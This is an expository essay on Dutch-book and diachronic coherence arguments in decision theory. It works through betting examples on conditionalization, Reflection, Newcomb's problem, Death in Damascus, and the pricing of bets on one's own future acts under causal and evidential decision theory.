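# Dutch-book and diachronic coherence arguments in decision theory

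## Bets, sure losses and two ways to value an act

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds individually acceptable but that together lose the agent money however things turn out. Philosophers count it against a rule for belief or choice if following the rule would lead an agent to accept a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", where Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a cunning bettor could profit from anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability.

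Later authors spread the bets over time to test how an agent plans to revise her beliefs and, more recently, how she chooses. Testing her choices belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires should act. Its two leading rules, evidential and causal decision theory, recommend different acts when an act is a sign of something good but doesn't help cause it. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969. A proof that people who follow one of the rules can be certain to lose money would be a new kind of evidence in that dispute.

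### Credence as a price

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. A unit bet on the claim is a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A ticket on rain tomorrow is worth 0.6 × $1 = $0.60 to an agent with credence 0.6 in rain. She is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price, and she expects to gain by buying it for less or selling it for more. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti identified credence with this betting price. Others treat the price only as a way to measure credence, since a person can surely believe something to some degree without being ready to bet on it.

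Now suppose that the agent has credence 0.6 in rain and also credence 0.6 in no rain. A bookie sells her both tickets.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Both together | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

She pays $1.20 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1. Each purchase is fair by her own credences, and the bookie needs no opinion about the weather. If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bookie would have bought both tickets from her for $0.80 and collected $1. Only credences that sum to 1 rule out both losing trades.

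The general result, the Dutch Book theorem, covers all the basic axioms of probability: no credence is below 0, a logical truth has credence 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Betting prices that break any of these axioms allow a book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss against prices that obey the axioms. Without the converse, the theorem would give an agent little reason to obey the axioms, because she might be just as exposed to a sure loss if she did. Neither result settles what a sure loss shows about her rationality.

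Moving from an agent's credences to her betting prices requires assuming that she values each extra dollar equally and that she would take together any bets she would take singly. The second assumption can fail, since someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 wagers but sensibly refuse to take both. Writers usually deal with this by stating the payoffs in utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, or by imagining an agent who cares only about money.

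For bets on one's own conduct, the more important assumption is that buying the ticket does not change the chance that it pays. The online essay *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* gives a counterexample in which the ticket pays if the agent buys no bets today. She may be nearly certain that she will buy none, yet she should pay next to nothing for the ticket, because buying it would make the claim false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares such a bet to a thermometer that alters the temperature of the liquid it measures.

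### Bets with a condition, and bets over time

A conditional bet lapses, and the seller returns the stake, unless a stated condition holds. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that the wind will turn west tonight, and credence 0.4 that it will turn west and bring rain. Her conditional credence in rain, given a west wind, is the ratio 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. In general,

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not 0.

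Her fair price for a $1 bet on rain, conditional on a west wind, is also $0.80, and she can check this by building it from two unconditional bets. The first pays $1 if the wind turns west and it rains, and at her credences it costs $0.40. The second pays $0.80 if the wind does not turn west, and it costs 0.5 × $0.80 = $0.40. Together they cost $0.80. If the wind does not turn west, she gets her $0.80 back, as if the seller had called the bet off. If it does, she has a $1 bet on rain for which she paid $0.80. The pair therefore has the same payoffs as the conditional bet, so if an agent priced the conditional bet differently from the pair, a bookie could buy whichever she priced lower and sell her the other at the higher price.

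Setting the bet's expected gain to zero gives the same price. At price q, the agent wins 1 − q with probability P(A and E), loses q with probability P(not-A and E), and otherwise breaks even, so the expected gain is zero when q = P(A and E) / P(E). The requirement that P(E) be positive will be a problem later, when the condition is an act that the agent is certain she will not perform.

In a diachronic Dutch book, the bookie offers bets at different times. He might sell the agent a ticket on Monday and buy it back for less on Tuesday, having foreseen on Monday that her price would fall. To have a Dutch book, he must start with a complete plan for which bets to offer in each possible course of events, and the plan must leave him ahead in all of them. Such a plan is often called a Dutch strategy.

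When bets are placed over time, the bookie may learn things that the agent has not, which would spoil the test. A bookie who has already seen the coin land can take money from anybody, however sensible her credences, and her loss shows only that she was less well informed. The bookie is therefore usually required to know no more than the agent does, so he can use only her credences, her plans and news that reaches them both. Christopher Hitchcock argued for this restriction in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books accepts it as at most a necessary condition for a book to count against the agent, since some books that require no special knowledge still seem to prove nothing against her. And if a book is supposed to expose an inconsistency in someone's credences, it is hard to see why anyone's knowledge should matter, since credences are consistent or inconsistent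 regardless of what anyone knows.

### Two expectations of one act

An expected utility is an average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two rules differ over which probabilities to use. Write u(a, s) for the utility of doing a when the world is in state s. The conditional expectation of an act weights each state by the agent's credence in it given that she performs the act:

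E(U | a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s), summed over all states s.

The causal expectation weights each state by how probable it would be if she brought the act about, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence:

E(U | do a) = Σ P(s | do a) × u(a, s).

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. If the act has no influence on s, then P(s | do a) is P(s). Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest conditional expectation. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest causal expectation. Gibbard and Harper (1978) gave the classic statement of this distinction in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They called the conditional quantity an act's value, or how welcome the news of the act would be, and the causal quantity its utility, or how well the act serves the agent's goals.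 Causal decision theorists have since written the formula for causal expectation in several ways. David Lewis's version averages over complete hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's acts, and in ordinary cases it leads to the same choices.

Usually the two expectations agree. Studying makes a pass more probable by either reckoning. They part in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty if she foresaw that the agent would take both. Let the predictor be 99 per cent accurate, so that whichever act the agent performs, the probability that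 the predictor foresaw it is 0.99. Counting utility in dollars, the conditional expectations are:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box. For the causal expectations, let p be her credence that the million is in the opaque box. Nothing she does now can change the contents, so the same p goes into both sums:

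- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p may be, and an agent who follows CDT takes both.

The value of p depends on her act credence, which is her credence that she will perform a given act. If her act credence for taking one box is 0.5, then p is also 0.5, and the causal expectations are 500,000 and 501,000. If it rises to 0.9, p becomes 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and the expectations become 892,000 and 893,000. A change in her act credence shifts both expectations by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

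Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind would have done better to take it. The two sides still disagree. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, for instance, takes Newcomb cases to support CDT and other cases, devised by Arif Ahmed, to support EDT, and concludes that neither theory is adequate as it stands.

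### Death in Damascus

An agent who follows CDT knows what to do in Newcomb's problem, but Gibbard and Harper described a case in which she may not. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, but Death's appointment book had listed Aleppo all along, and Death finds him there. (An older version of the story appears in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, according to the web note *Death in Damascus*.) Suppose the man knows how the book works: someone drew it up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions of where he would be, and he dies only if it lists the city he is in. His choice tonight cannot change the entry, but it is excellent evidence of what the entry is.

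*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) assigns values to the outcomes in a version with a perfect predictor. The agent values her life at $1,000, and the journey to Aleppo costs $1. Death is in Damascus given that she stays and in Aleppo given that she flees, so the conditional expectation is 0 for staying and −1 for fleeing. An agent who follows EDT therefore stays and saves the dollar.

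The causal expectations depend on where she thinks Death is. With a perfect predictor, her credence that he is in Damascus equals her credence, x, that she will stay. Staying saves her life if Death is in Aleppo, so its causal expectation is 1,000 × (1 − x). Fleeing saves her life if Death is in Damascus, so its causal expectation is 1,000 × x − 1.

| Act credence for staying | Causal expectation of staying | Causal expectation of fleeing |
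|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 899 |
| 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 99 |

The more confident she is that she will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. Here her act credence determines which act ranks higher, because which city is better depends on where Death is. Neither act is ratifiable, meaning that neither still has the highest causal expectation once she is certain that she will perform it.

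This does not yet show that CDT gives her bad advice, or any definite advice. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, holds that an agent must always evaluate her acts by her current causal expectations but need not act on the result straight away. Her current preference to flee is evidence of what she will do, and therefore of where Death is, so she should take it into account before she moves. On the numbers above, her credences stop shifting at 0.5005, where the two cities tie. Isaac Levi held that an agent who is still deliberating has no credences about her own choice, which would leave no x to put into the formulas. Joyce disagrees, and most of the arguments about betting against CDT require deliberating agents to have such credences.

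Some philosophers also doubt that the two expectations ever differ for a reflective agent. Ellery Eells argued that a predictor can foresee a choice only through the beliefs and desires that produce it. If so, an agent who already knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the opaque box from her act, so P(s | a) equals P(s) for her, and even by EDT she should take both boxes. Paul Horwich objected that she might know her beliefs and desires without knowing which choice they will produce. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) examines a later version of Eells's idea, by Simon Huttegger, that models deliberation as a gradual process. In this model, the evidential agent does come to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Khan finds that in Death in Damascus, however, the model makes the two theories agree only under further and more questionable assumptions. The two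 expectations can therefore still differ for some agents and in some problems.

The agent who is 90 per cent sure that she will stay in Damascus has a conditional expectation of −1 for fleeing and a causal expectation of 899. Her conditional credences seem to fix the fair price of a bet, made in advance and void if she stays, on how fleeing would turn out. But if she follows CDT, she uses the causal expectation when the time comes to choose. She then seems to put two prices on the same thing, which is what ruined the agent with the two rain tickets. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, argue that causal agents can lose money in a related way. Unlike the rain, however, an act is under the agent's control, and she can anticipate the bookie's offers. When the two expectations of an act differ, can a bookie who knows no more than she does trade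 on the difference and come out ahead whatever she does?

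## Why planned changes of credence should match conditional credences

An agent has a credence today in a claim H conditional on a claim E, and she may also plan how confident to be in H once she learns E. Conditionalization is the rule that these two numbers should match, so if she learns E and nothing more, her new credence in H should equal her old P(H | E). David Lewis devised a diachronic Dutch book against anyone who plans otherwise, and Paul Teller first reported it in print in 1973. Philosophers later applied a similar strategy to agents' choices.

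### Lewis's book

Let H be the claim that a patient has an infection, and E the claim that a test, due back on Tuesday, is positive. On Monday the agent has credence 0.5 in a positive test and credence 0.6 in an infection given a positive test. But she plans to have credence 0.5 in an infection if the test is positive.

On Monday the bookie sells her two bets. The conditional bet costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the patient is infected, but the $0.60 is refunded if the test is negative. The side bet costs 0.5 × $0.10 = $0.05 and pays $0.10 if the test is positive. If the test is positive, the bookie buys back the conditional bet on Tuesday for $0.50, which is her fair price by then.

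| | Positive, infected | Positive, not infected | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | 0 |
| Side bet, bought for $0.05 | +$0.05 | +$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Tuesday's sale for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 | no sale |
| Total | −$0.05 | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

Every trade is fair by the credences she has when she makes it. The bookie earns his profit by selling the bet on infection for $0.60 and buying it back for $0.50. Without the side bet she would lose $0.10 after a positive test and break even after a negative one. The side bet spreads that loss over both cases, and her sure loss is the probability of E times the gap between the two credences:

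P(E) × (P(H | E) − planned credence in H) = 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05.

If she had planned to raise her credence to 0.7, the bookie would have reversed the trades in H, buying from her at $0.60 on Monday and selling to her at $0.70 on Tuesday.

The bookie needs to know on Monday how the agent plans to change her credence. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that a perfectly rational person can buy a $1 ticket on a claim for $0.60, see her credence fall to 0.4 on new evidence, and then buy a $1 ticket on the claim's negation for $0.60. She is now certain to lose $0.20, but nobody who knew only what she knew could have foreseen this, because the evidence might have raised her credence instead. Bas van Fraassen made the related point about Lewis's Dutch book that if the agent has no plan, and her credence after a positive test might turn out to be 0.5 or 0.7, the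 bookie can't tell on Monday whether to sell her the conditional bet or buy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books, the argument therefore shows at most that an agent should not commit herself in advance to a rule other than conditionalization, which leaves open whether she must have a rule at all.

Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that no strategy of this kind works against an agent who plans to conditionalize. By her Monday credences, her expected gain from Monday's trades is zero because they are fair. The trades that follow a positive test are fair by her Tuesday credences, which are her Monday credences conditional on a positive test, so on Monday her expected gain from these trades is also zero. The same holds for a negative test. Her expected gain from the whole strategy is therefore zero, but it would be negative if the strategy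 lost her money in every case.

This reasoning assumes that the agent knows in advance what evidence she might receive. The possible pieces of evidence must exclude one another and cover every case, so that she learns that the test is positive exactly when it is positive. The bookie, as usual, must learn only what she learns. The payoffs must also not depend on which plan she has adopted, a condition that fails in some problems discussed later. The formula for P(H | E) requires E to have positive probability, though Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, proves both results for many cases in which the evidence has probability zero.

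### When pieces of evidence overlap

If the possible pieces of evidence do not exclude one another, even an agent who conditionalizes can be open to a sure loss. Gallow imagines a psychology experiment in which a participant will enter a room containing an object. The object is either green or blue and either a sphere or a cube, but she knows that it is not a blue cube. She will see its colour but not its shape if the room is lit, and feel its shape if the room is dark. A truthful friend who has already been inside tells her that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical.

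Suppose she still has credence 1/3 in each of three possibilities, that the object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Learning either that it is green or that it is spherical rules out one possibility, so if she conditionalizes, her credence in a green sphere rises to 1/2. The bookie can therefore buy from her, for $2, a ticket that pays $6 if the object is a green sphere, and sell it back to her for $3 after she learns one of these facts. She loses $1 whatever the object is, and he doesn't need to know which fact she learned.

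Skyrms's result does not apply here, because the object can be green without her learning that it is. Suppose that if it is a green sphere, she is equally likely to learn its colour or its shape. Then the probability that she learns "green" is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and her credence in a green sphere, given that she learns "green", is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. If she conditionalized on having learned that the object is green, her credence would stay at 1/3 and the bookie would make nothing. Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield recommend this rule. Gallow objects that it doesn't fit the case as described, since she would become certain that "green" was all she learned, which is more than her evidence supports.

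Gallow uses the experiment to argue that Lewis's premises undermine his conclusion. If the friend had said that the participant would learn either "green" or "blue", the possible pieces of evidence would have excluded one another, and she would have had to conditionalize on "green" to avoid Lewis's Dutch book. If the friend had said "cubical" or "spherical", she would have had to conditionalize on "spherical" for the same reason. If the right response to a piece of evidence depends only on the evidence and one's earlier credences, she should also conditionalize when the two things she might learn are "green" and "spherical", and she then loses $1. So anyone who holds that conditionalization is always right must accept that a rational agent can be exposed to a sure loss, and must give up a premise of Lewis's argument. The alternative is to restrict conditionalization to cases in which the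 possible pieces of evidence exclude one another.

A defender of Lewis could deny that such cases arise. Lewis took the possible pieces of evidence to be fully detailed descriptions of an agent's possible experiences, and two such descriptions cannot both be true. Gallow finds this implausible for actual people, since someone who looks up at the night sky doesn't learn how many stars are in view. A defender could also say that whoever learns "green" also learns that this is what she has learned. Gallow answers with Timothy Williamson's example of a distant clock. Someone who glimpses the clock learns only that the hand lies within some range, and she knows that the hand is never right at the edge of that range. If she always knew exactly which range she had learned, she could rule out its edges, and her evidence would then support a narrower range than it does.

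Das (2022), in *Externalism and exploitability*, finds a related conflict between Lewis's book and evidence externalism, the view that a person's evidence can include facts about the world outside her mind. Suppose, for example, that an agent knows that a wall will look red to her, and has credence 0.9 that it is red. If it is red, then on the externalist view she can learn this by looking, and her credence rises to 1. If the lighting is deceptive, she learns only that the wall looks red, and her credence stays at 0.9. A bookie buys from her, for $0.90, a ticket that pays $1 if the wall is red, and later sells it back at whatever price she then thinks fair. She loses $0.10 if the wall is red and breaks even if it is not. Das concludes that the conflict casts doubt on using diachronic books to justify plans for changing one's credences.

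An externalist might instead give up Lewis's argument, but Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, calls this a difficult choice because Lewis's Dutch book is one of the most influential arguments for conditionalization. Schwarz sees less reason to be an externalist and, in *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, rejects the popular idea that externalism is needed to answer sceptics who doubt that we know anything about the outside world. These worries are milder when the evidence is the agent's own act, because her possible acts exclude one another and she normally knows which one she has performed.

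### Reflection

In 1984 van Fraassen used the same kind of book to argue for a principle about an agent's opinion of her own future credences. His principle of Reflection is

P(A | my later credence in A will be r) = r,

provided that the condition has positive probability. An agent who obeys it treats her later self as an expert. If she found out today that she would have credence 0.9 in A next week, she would adopt 0.9 now. It follows that her present credence in A equals the average of the later credences that she thinks she may have, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is.

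The Dutch book against someone who violates Reflection is Lewis's book with E replaced by a proposition about her future credence. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) describes Delia, who is going out for the evening and has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She has credence 0.2 that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and have credence 0.9 that kebabs are healthy. Conditional on this, her present credence that they are healthy is still 0.7.

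Early in the evening the bookie sells Delia, for $0.04, a side bet that pays $0.20 if her credence at ten is 0.9. He also buys from her, for $0.70, a $1 bet that kebabs are healthy, conditional on her credence at ten being 0.9. If her credence at ten is 0.9, he sells the kebab bet back to her for $0.90, so she loses $0.20 on that bet and gains $0.16 on the side bet. If her credence is anything else, the kebab bet lapses and she loses the $0.04 she paid for the side bet. Either way she loses $0.04, which is again the probability of the condition times the gap, 0.2 × 0.2.

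Yet Delia seems reasonable. She expects drink, not evidence, to make her more confident, so she has no reason to defer to what she will think at ten. David Christensen gave a starker case in 1991. A man has just taken a drug called LSQ. He expects it to convince him within the hour that he can fly, and it has no other effect. To obey Reflection, he would have to be confident now that he can fly, on the supposition that he will soon believe it. In William Talbott's example, also from 1991, a woman is nearly certain that she had spaghetti last night. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten, and will give credence 0.1 to having had spaghetti that night, because she has it about one night in ten. To obey Reflection, she would have to give this credence 0.1 now, on the supposition that she will do so next year.

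Hitchcock proposed requiring that the bookie know no more than the agent, which rules out the Dutch book in the spaghetti example. After a year, the agent will presumably have forgotten her first bets as well as what she ate, so a bookie who remembers those bets knows something she doesn't. But LSQ does not affect memory, and a bookie can take the man's money without knowing more than he does.

Christensen responded by denying that bets made at different times reveal an inconsistency that is generally irrational. This means the man on LSQ need not be irrational, but it also takes away the force of Lewis's Dutch book argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. Others have looked for a criterion that Delia meets and the agent with the infection test does not.

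In 2009 Rachael Briggs proposed that a Dutch book reveals incoherence only if the bets would lose money in every possible situation, including those in which the agent would not have accepted them. The two rain tickets for $1.20 meet this condition, because anyone who held them would lose $0.20, but Delia's three bets do not. If she held them all while sober, and kebabs were healthy, she would lose $0.04 on the side bet and gain $0.10 on the ticket that cost her $0.90. Her loss was guaranteed only because she would not buy that ticket unless she was drunk. Briggs concludes that Delia doubts herself but is not incoherent.

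Applying this test to Lewis's book is harder. If the infection test is negative and the patient is healthy, an agent who held all three of Lewis's bets would gain $0.45, because she would lose the side bet but keep the $0.50 from Tuesday's sale. Briggs avoids this result by considering only situations in which the evidence the agent gains is true. Mahtani objects that the test misclassifies some agents with this restriction, and that without it Lewis's book fails the test, as van Fraassen's does.

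Mahtani instead varies what the words mean. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is wrong but not inconsistent, because the sentence would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. No change of meaning can make a sentence and its negation true together. By analogy, Mahtani counts an agent's credences as incoherent only if some bets that the agent thinks fair would lose her money under every interpretation of the non-logical words. The rain tickets lose money whatever "rain" means. In Delia's case, suppose "credence" in the bets means half-credence. The condition "Delia's credence at ten is 0.9" is then false even if she is drunk, because a half-credence of 0.9 would be an impossible credence of 1.8. The conditional bet lapses, but the bookie, who goes by her actual state of mind, still sells her the ticket at ten. If kebabs are healthy, she comes out $0.06 ahead.

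Such changes of meaning don't affect Lewis's book, since its bets don't mention credences, but Mahtani leaves open whether the book succeeds. The bookie must know how the agent will respond to learning E, and it is unclear whether he should be allowed to know how she will respond if she has also forgotten something in the meantime. An agent who conditionalizes on everything she learns never forgets, yet forgetting hardly seems incoherent. The problem is less serious for a plan that covers only what to do if she learns E and forgets nothing.

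### What a loss over time proves

Few agents meet a bookie who knows their credences, so it is not obvious why a merely possible loss should count against anyone's rationality. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* answers by imagining a second person with the same credences who does meet the bookie and cares only about making money on each deal in front of her. She loses money that she could have kept. Her desires are odd but not irrational, and she maximizes expected utility, so the fault must lie in her credences, which the original agent shares. The paper expresses unease about the claim that she acts irrationally, since by stipulation she doesn't care about her total wealth.

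Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher raised a different objection to Dutch books spread over time. If the agent knows as much as the bookie, she can see on Monday that his offers lead to a sure loss, and a sophisticated chooser would refuse the first bets. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, defends Skyrms's 1993 answer, which is to make the bookie persistent. In the infection case, suppose that after a positive test he will offer to buy a ticket on infection for $0.50 whatever she did on Monday, and that she knows she will accept. By her Monday credences, that sale has an expected value of 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.60) = −$0.05, and refusing Monday's bets won't prevent it. Suppose the bookie also pays her a cent for each trade she accepts. Each of Monday's bets then improves her prospects by a cent, whatever she does on Tuesday, so she should take both. She knows on Monday that she will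 lose $0.02 after a positive test and $0.03 after a negative one.

Skyrms's answer also resolves the worry that bets may be acceptable singly but not together, because each of Monday's bets is worth taking even when the agent takes all the later ones into account. It shows that the loss comes from Tuesday's sale. On Monday she already expected to lose by that sale, and Monday's bets only make the expected loss certain.

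Levi accepted that such an agent loses money but denied that she is irrational. If a bookie offered all his bets at once, she could refuse the whole set and be better off whatever happened. On Monday she has no such option, because she can predict Tuesday's choice but cannot make it yet, so she never chooses an act when a better one is available. Levi compared her loss to a tax on her attitudes, and saw no general duty to change one's attitudes to escape a tax. He thought doing so would be like the fox deciding the grapes were sour.

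Rabinowicz replies with a modified case. Suppose that on Monday the agent could settle her choices for both days, and would stick to them, but she instead decides about each offer when it comes. She can now refuse every bet, just as she can when all the bets come at once. In both cases she loses money because she decides on the offers separately, and she would avoid the loss if she considered them together. Rabinowicz concludes that all such arguments support the conditional advice that an agent who will make her decisions separately should have credences and preferences that make it safe to do so. He thinks the advice has more force for bets spread over time, since people can easily consider simultaneous offers together but often cannot bind themselves for the future.

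Levi answered that ignoring any available option is itself irrational, so the fault lies in deciding on the offers separately, not in the agent's attitudes. Rabinowicz finds this too demanding, because everyone who deliberates leaves out more detailed versions of the options. He does require that if some available options are sure to turn out better than one the agent is considering, she also consider at least one of them. But an agent who takes the offers one by one never considers accepting them all, so she meets this requirement even though she overlooks the option of refusing them all.

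Rabinowicz agrees with Levi that an agent should not do just anything to avoid the tax, and gives Reflection as an example of a constraint that is not compelling in itself. The agent waiting for the test result can protect herself on Monday by changing her plan, without believing anything against her evidence. To protect herself by obeying Reflection, Delia would have to trust a judgement she has good reason to distrust. She would do better to arrange beforehand not to bet after drinking.

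## How to price an early bet on one's own act

Lewis's Dutch book exploits an agent's plans for what she will later believe, but a bookie can also sell her bets on her own future acts. Suppose that on Monday she can buy a ticket that pays an amount X if she performs act a on Tuesday, and nothing otherwise. X may depend on things she doesn't know, such as what a predictor has put in a box.

### The formula

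Write x(s) for what the ticket pays if she performs a when the world is in state s. She collects x(s) only if a and s both hold, so the ticket's expected payoff is

Σ P(a and s) × x(s) = P(a) × Σ P(s | a) × x(s) = P(a) × E(X | a).

Her fair price is therefore her act credence for a times E(X | a), the expectation of X given a. If the seller refunds the price whenever she does something other than a, the ticket becomes a conditional bet, like the bet on rain given a west wind. Her fair price is then E(X | a) for any positive act credence.

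These sums use the credences she has before she buys the ticket. They give the right price only if buying it affects neither the act nor X.

Given that condition, CDT and EDT agents arrive at the same price. On Monday the agent can only choose whether to buy, so she treats Tuesday's act as an uncertain event. If she follows CDT, she weights each payoff by P(a and s | do buy), which equals P(a and s) if buying influences neither the act a nor the state s. This joint credence includes any correlation between the act and the state, whatever its source. If she follows EDT, she uses P(a and s | buy), which also equals P(a and s) unless buying is evidence about a or s. The two prices could differ if, for example, people who buy such tickets tended to be one-boxers, but buying did not make them so.

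In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) uses a Rolex to contrast two ways of supposing that something is true. Learning that you have a Rolex rather than a Timex should make you more confident that you are rich, but buying the Rolex makes you poorer because it costs more. Someone unsure of her wealth might bet on Monday that she is rich, on condition that she buys a Rolex on Tuesday. She should price the bet as if she were going to learn of the purchase, even though she will make it herself, because the bet depends only on whether rich people are the ones who buy Rolexes.

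### Two prices in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the agent's credence that she will take one box is 0.4, and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate whichever act she performs. Her credences on Monday are then as follows:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 0.396 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| She takes both | 0.006 | 0.594 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.402 | 0.598 | 1 |

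She gives probability 0.4 to taking one box, and 0.396 to taking one box and the opaque box being full. A bet that pays $1 if the opaque box is full, with its price refunded unless she takes one box, is therefore worth 0.396 / 0.4 = $0.99 to her. If the bet instead pays nothing and gives no refund when she doesn't take one box, it is worth 0.4 × $0.99 = $0.396. She should accept these prices whether she follows CDT or EDT.

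When she chooses on Tuesday, if she follows EDT, she still evaluates taking one box using a credence of 0.99 that the opaque box is full. If she follows CDT, she uses her unconditional credence of 0.402 for both acts, since neither can change the contents. A bet that pays $1 if she takes one box and finds it full now adds only $0.402 to the causal expectation of taking one box. This is $0.588 less than Monday's price, and a bookie might exploit the gap by buying the bet back as she chooses.

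If her act credence for one box rose, the unconditional credence would rise with it, but the conditional bet would still be worth $0.99. This is because Fusco requires the predictor to be 99 per cent accurate given each act, however the agent's act credences shift. Being right about most people is not enough. Fusco quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who thought on first hearing of the problem that a predictor could be right 90 per cent of the time by predicting that everyone would take both boxes. Such a predictor would never fill the opaque box, so a bet that the box is full would be worthless even on condition that the agent took one box.

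The gap can arise without a predictor. Joyce discusses Andy Egan's case of an agent who wonders whether to shoot a king. The world will be better if she kills him, but he will have her tortured if she misses. Of people in her position, 30 per cent have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they would miss. The lesion also gives 70 per cent of those who have it the nerve to shoot, while only 10 per cent of the others shoot. Her act credence for shooting is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28, and her credence that she has the lesion, given that she shoots, is 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75. A $1 bet that she has the lesion, void unless she shoots, is therefore worth $0.75 in advance. When she follows CDT in deciding whether to shoot, she uses 0.30 as the probability that she has the lesion, because shooting does not cause lesions.

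### Can a deliberating agent have act credences?

Wolfgang Spohn shares Levi's view that an agent should have no credences about the options among which she is currently choosing. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument with an example. Suppose act *a* is worse than act *b* by 4 units of utility. If a ticket costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent performs *a*, its net gain of 5 makes *a* the better act, so she should buy the ticket and perform *a*. If the ticket instead costs 4 and pays 6, the gain is only 2, so she should refuse it and perform *b*. Both tickets cost two thirds of what they pay, so her willingness to buy depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds. Spohn concludes that she has no betting rate for *a*, and so no credence that her bets could reveal.

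Rabinowicz replies that she should buy the more expensive ticket only if she is sure that she would then perform act *a*, since betting on an act is not the same as deciding to perform it. If she is sure because she is certain of her own rationality, she can also predict her choice with certainty, which Spohn cannot allow.

A more cautious version of the argument requires only that the offer of a bet makes the act more probable. Then there is no credence, independent of the offer, for the bet to measure. But this reasoning applies just as well to acts in the distant future, and few philosophers would deny that people can have credences about those. Rabinowicz suggests measuring such credences with a bet that the agent will forget as soon as she has made it, and hear of again only after she has acted, so that it gives her no new motive. A defender of Spohn could answer that when the agent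 decides on the act and the bet together, she has no time to forget.

Levi treats the bet and the act as a single choice. An agent who prefers a to b is offered a ticket that pays $1 if she performs a. She now has four options, since she can perform either act with or without the ticket. At any price below $1, buying the ticket and performing a is better than performing a without it, so she should pay up to $1. If that price measured her credence, she would be certain that she will perform a. Levi also holds that an act is not available to an agent who is certain that she won't perform it. Only rational acts would then ever be available, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

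Rabinowicz objects that being willing to buy the ticket and perform *a* doesn't show that an agent is willing to buy the ticket alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he shouldn't accelerate. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that an agent with such doubts does not have the combination as an option. She is then predicting her act, not choosing it, and Levi doesn't object to her credences. He thinks act credences are useless, though not incoherent, for an agent who is deliberating, because she cannot use them to calculate expected values without making the theory of choice empty.

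This dispute therefore does not undermine the early price. Levi accepts that an agent at one stage of a plan may have credences about her choices at a later stage, just as she may about other people's choices. Spohn was more willing to extend the ban to future acts. Levi's view does cast doubt on the 0.402 that the agent uses on Tuesday. Given the predictor's accuracy, any credence c that the opaque box is full fixes an act credence p for taking one box, because c = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p). If c is 0.402, p must be 0.4. So if an agent may not have an act credence while she deliberates, she may not have a credence about the box either. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. A causal decision theorist could still recommend taking both boxes, since that is $1,000 better whatever the opaque box contains, but she would have no credence with which to price a bet on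 its contents.

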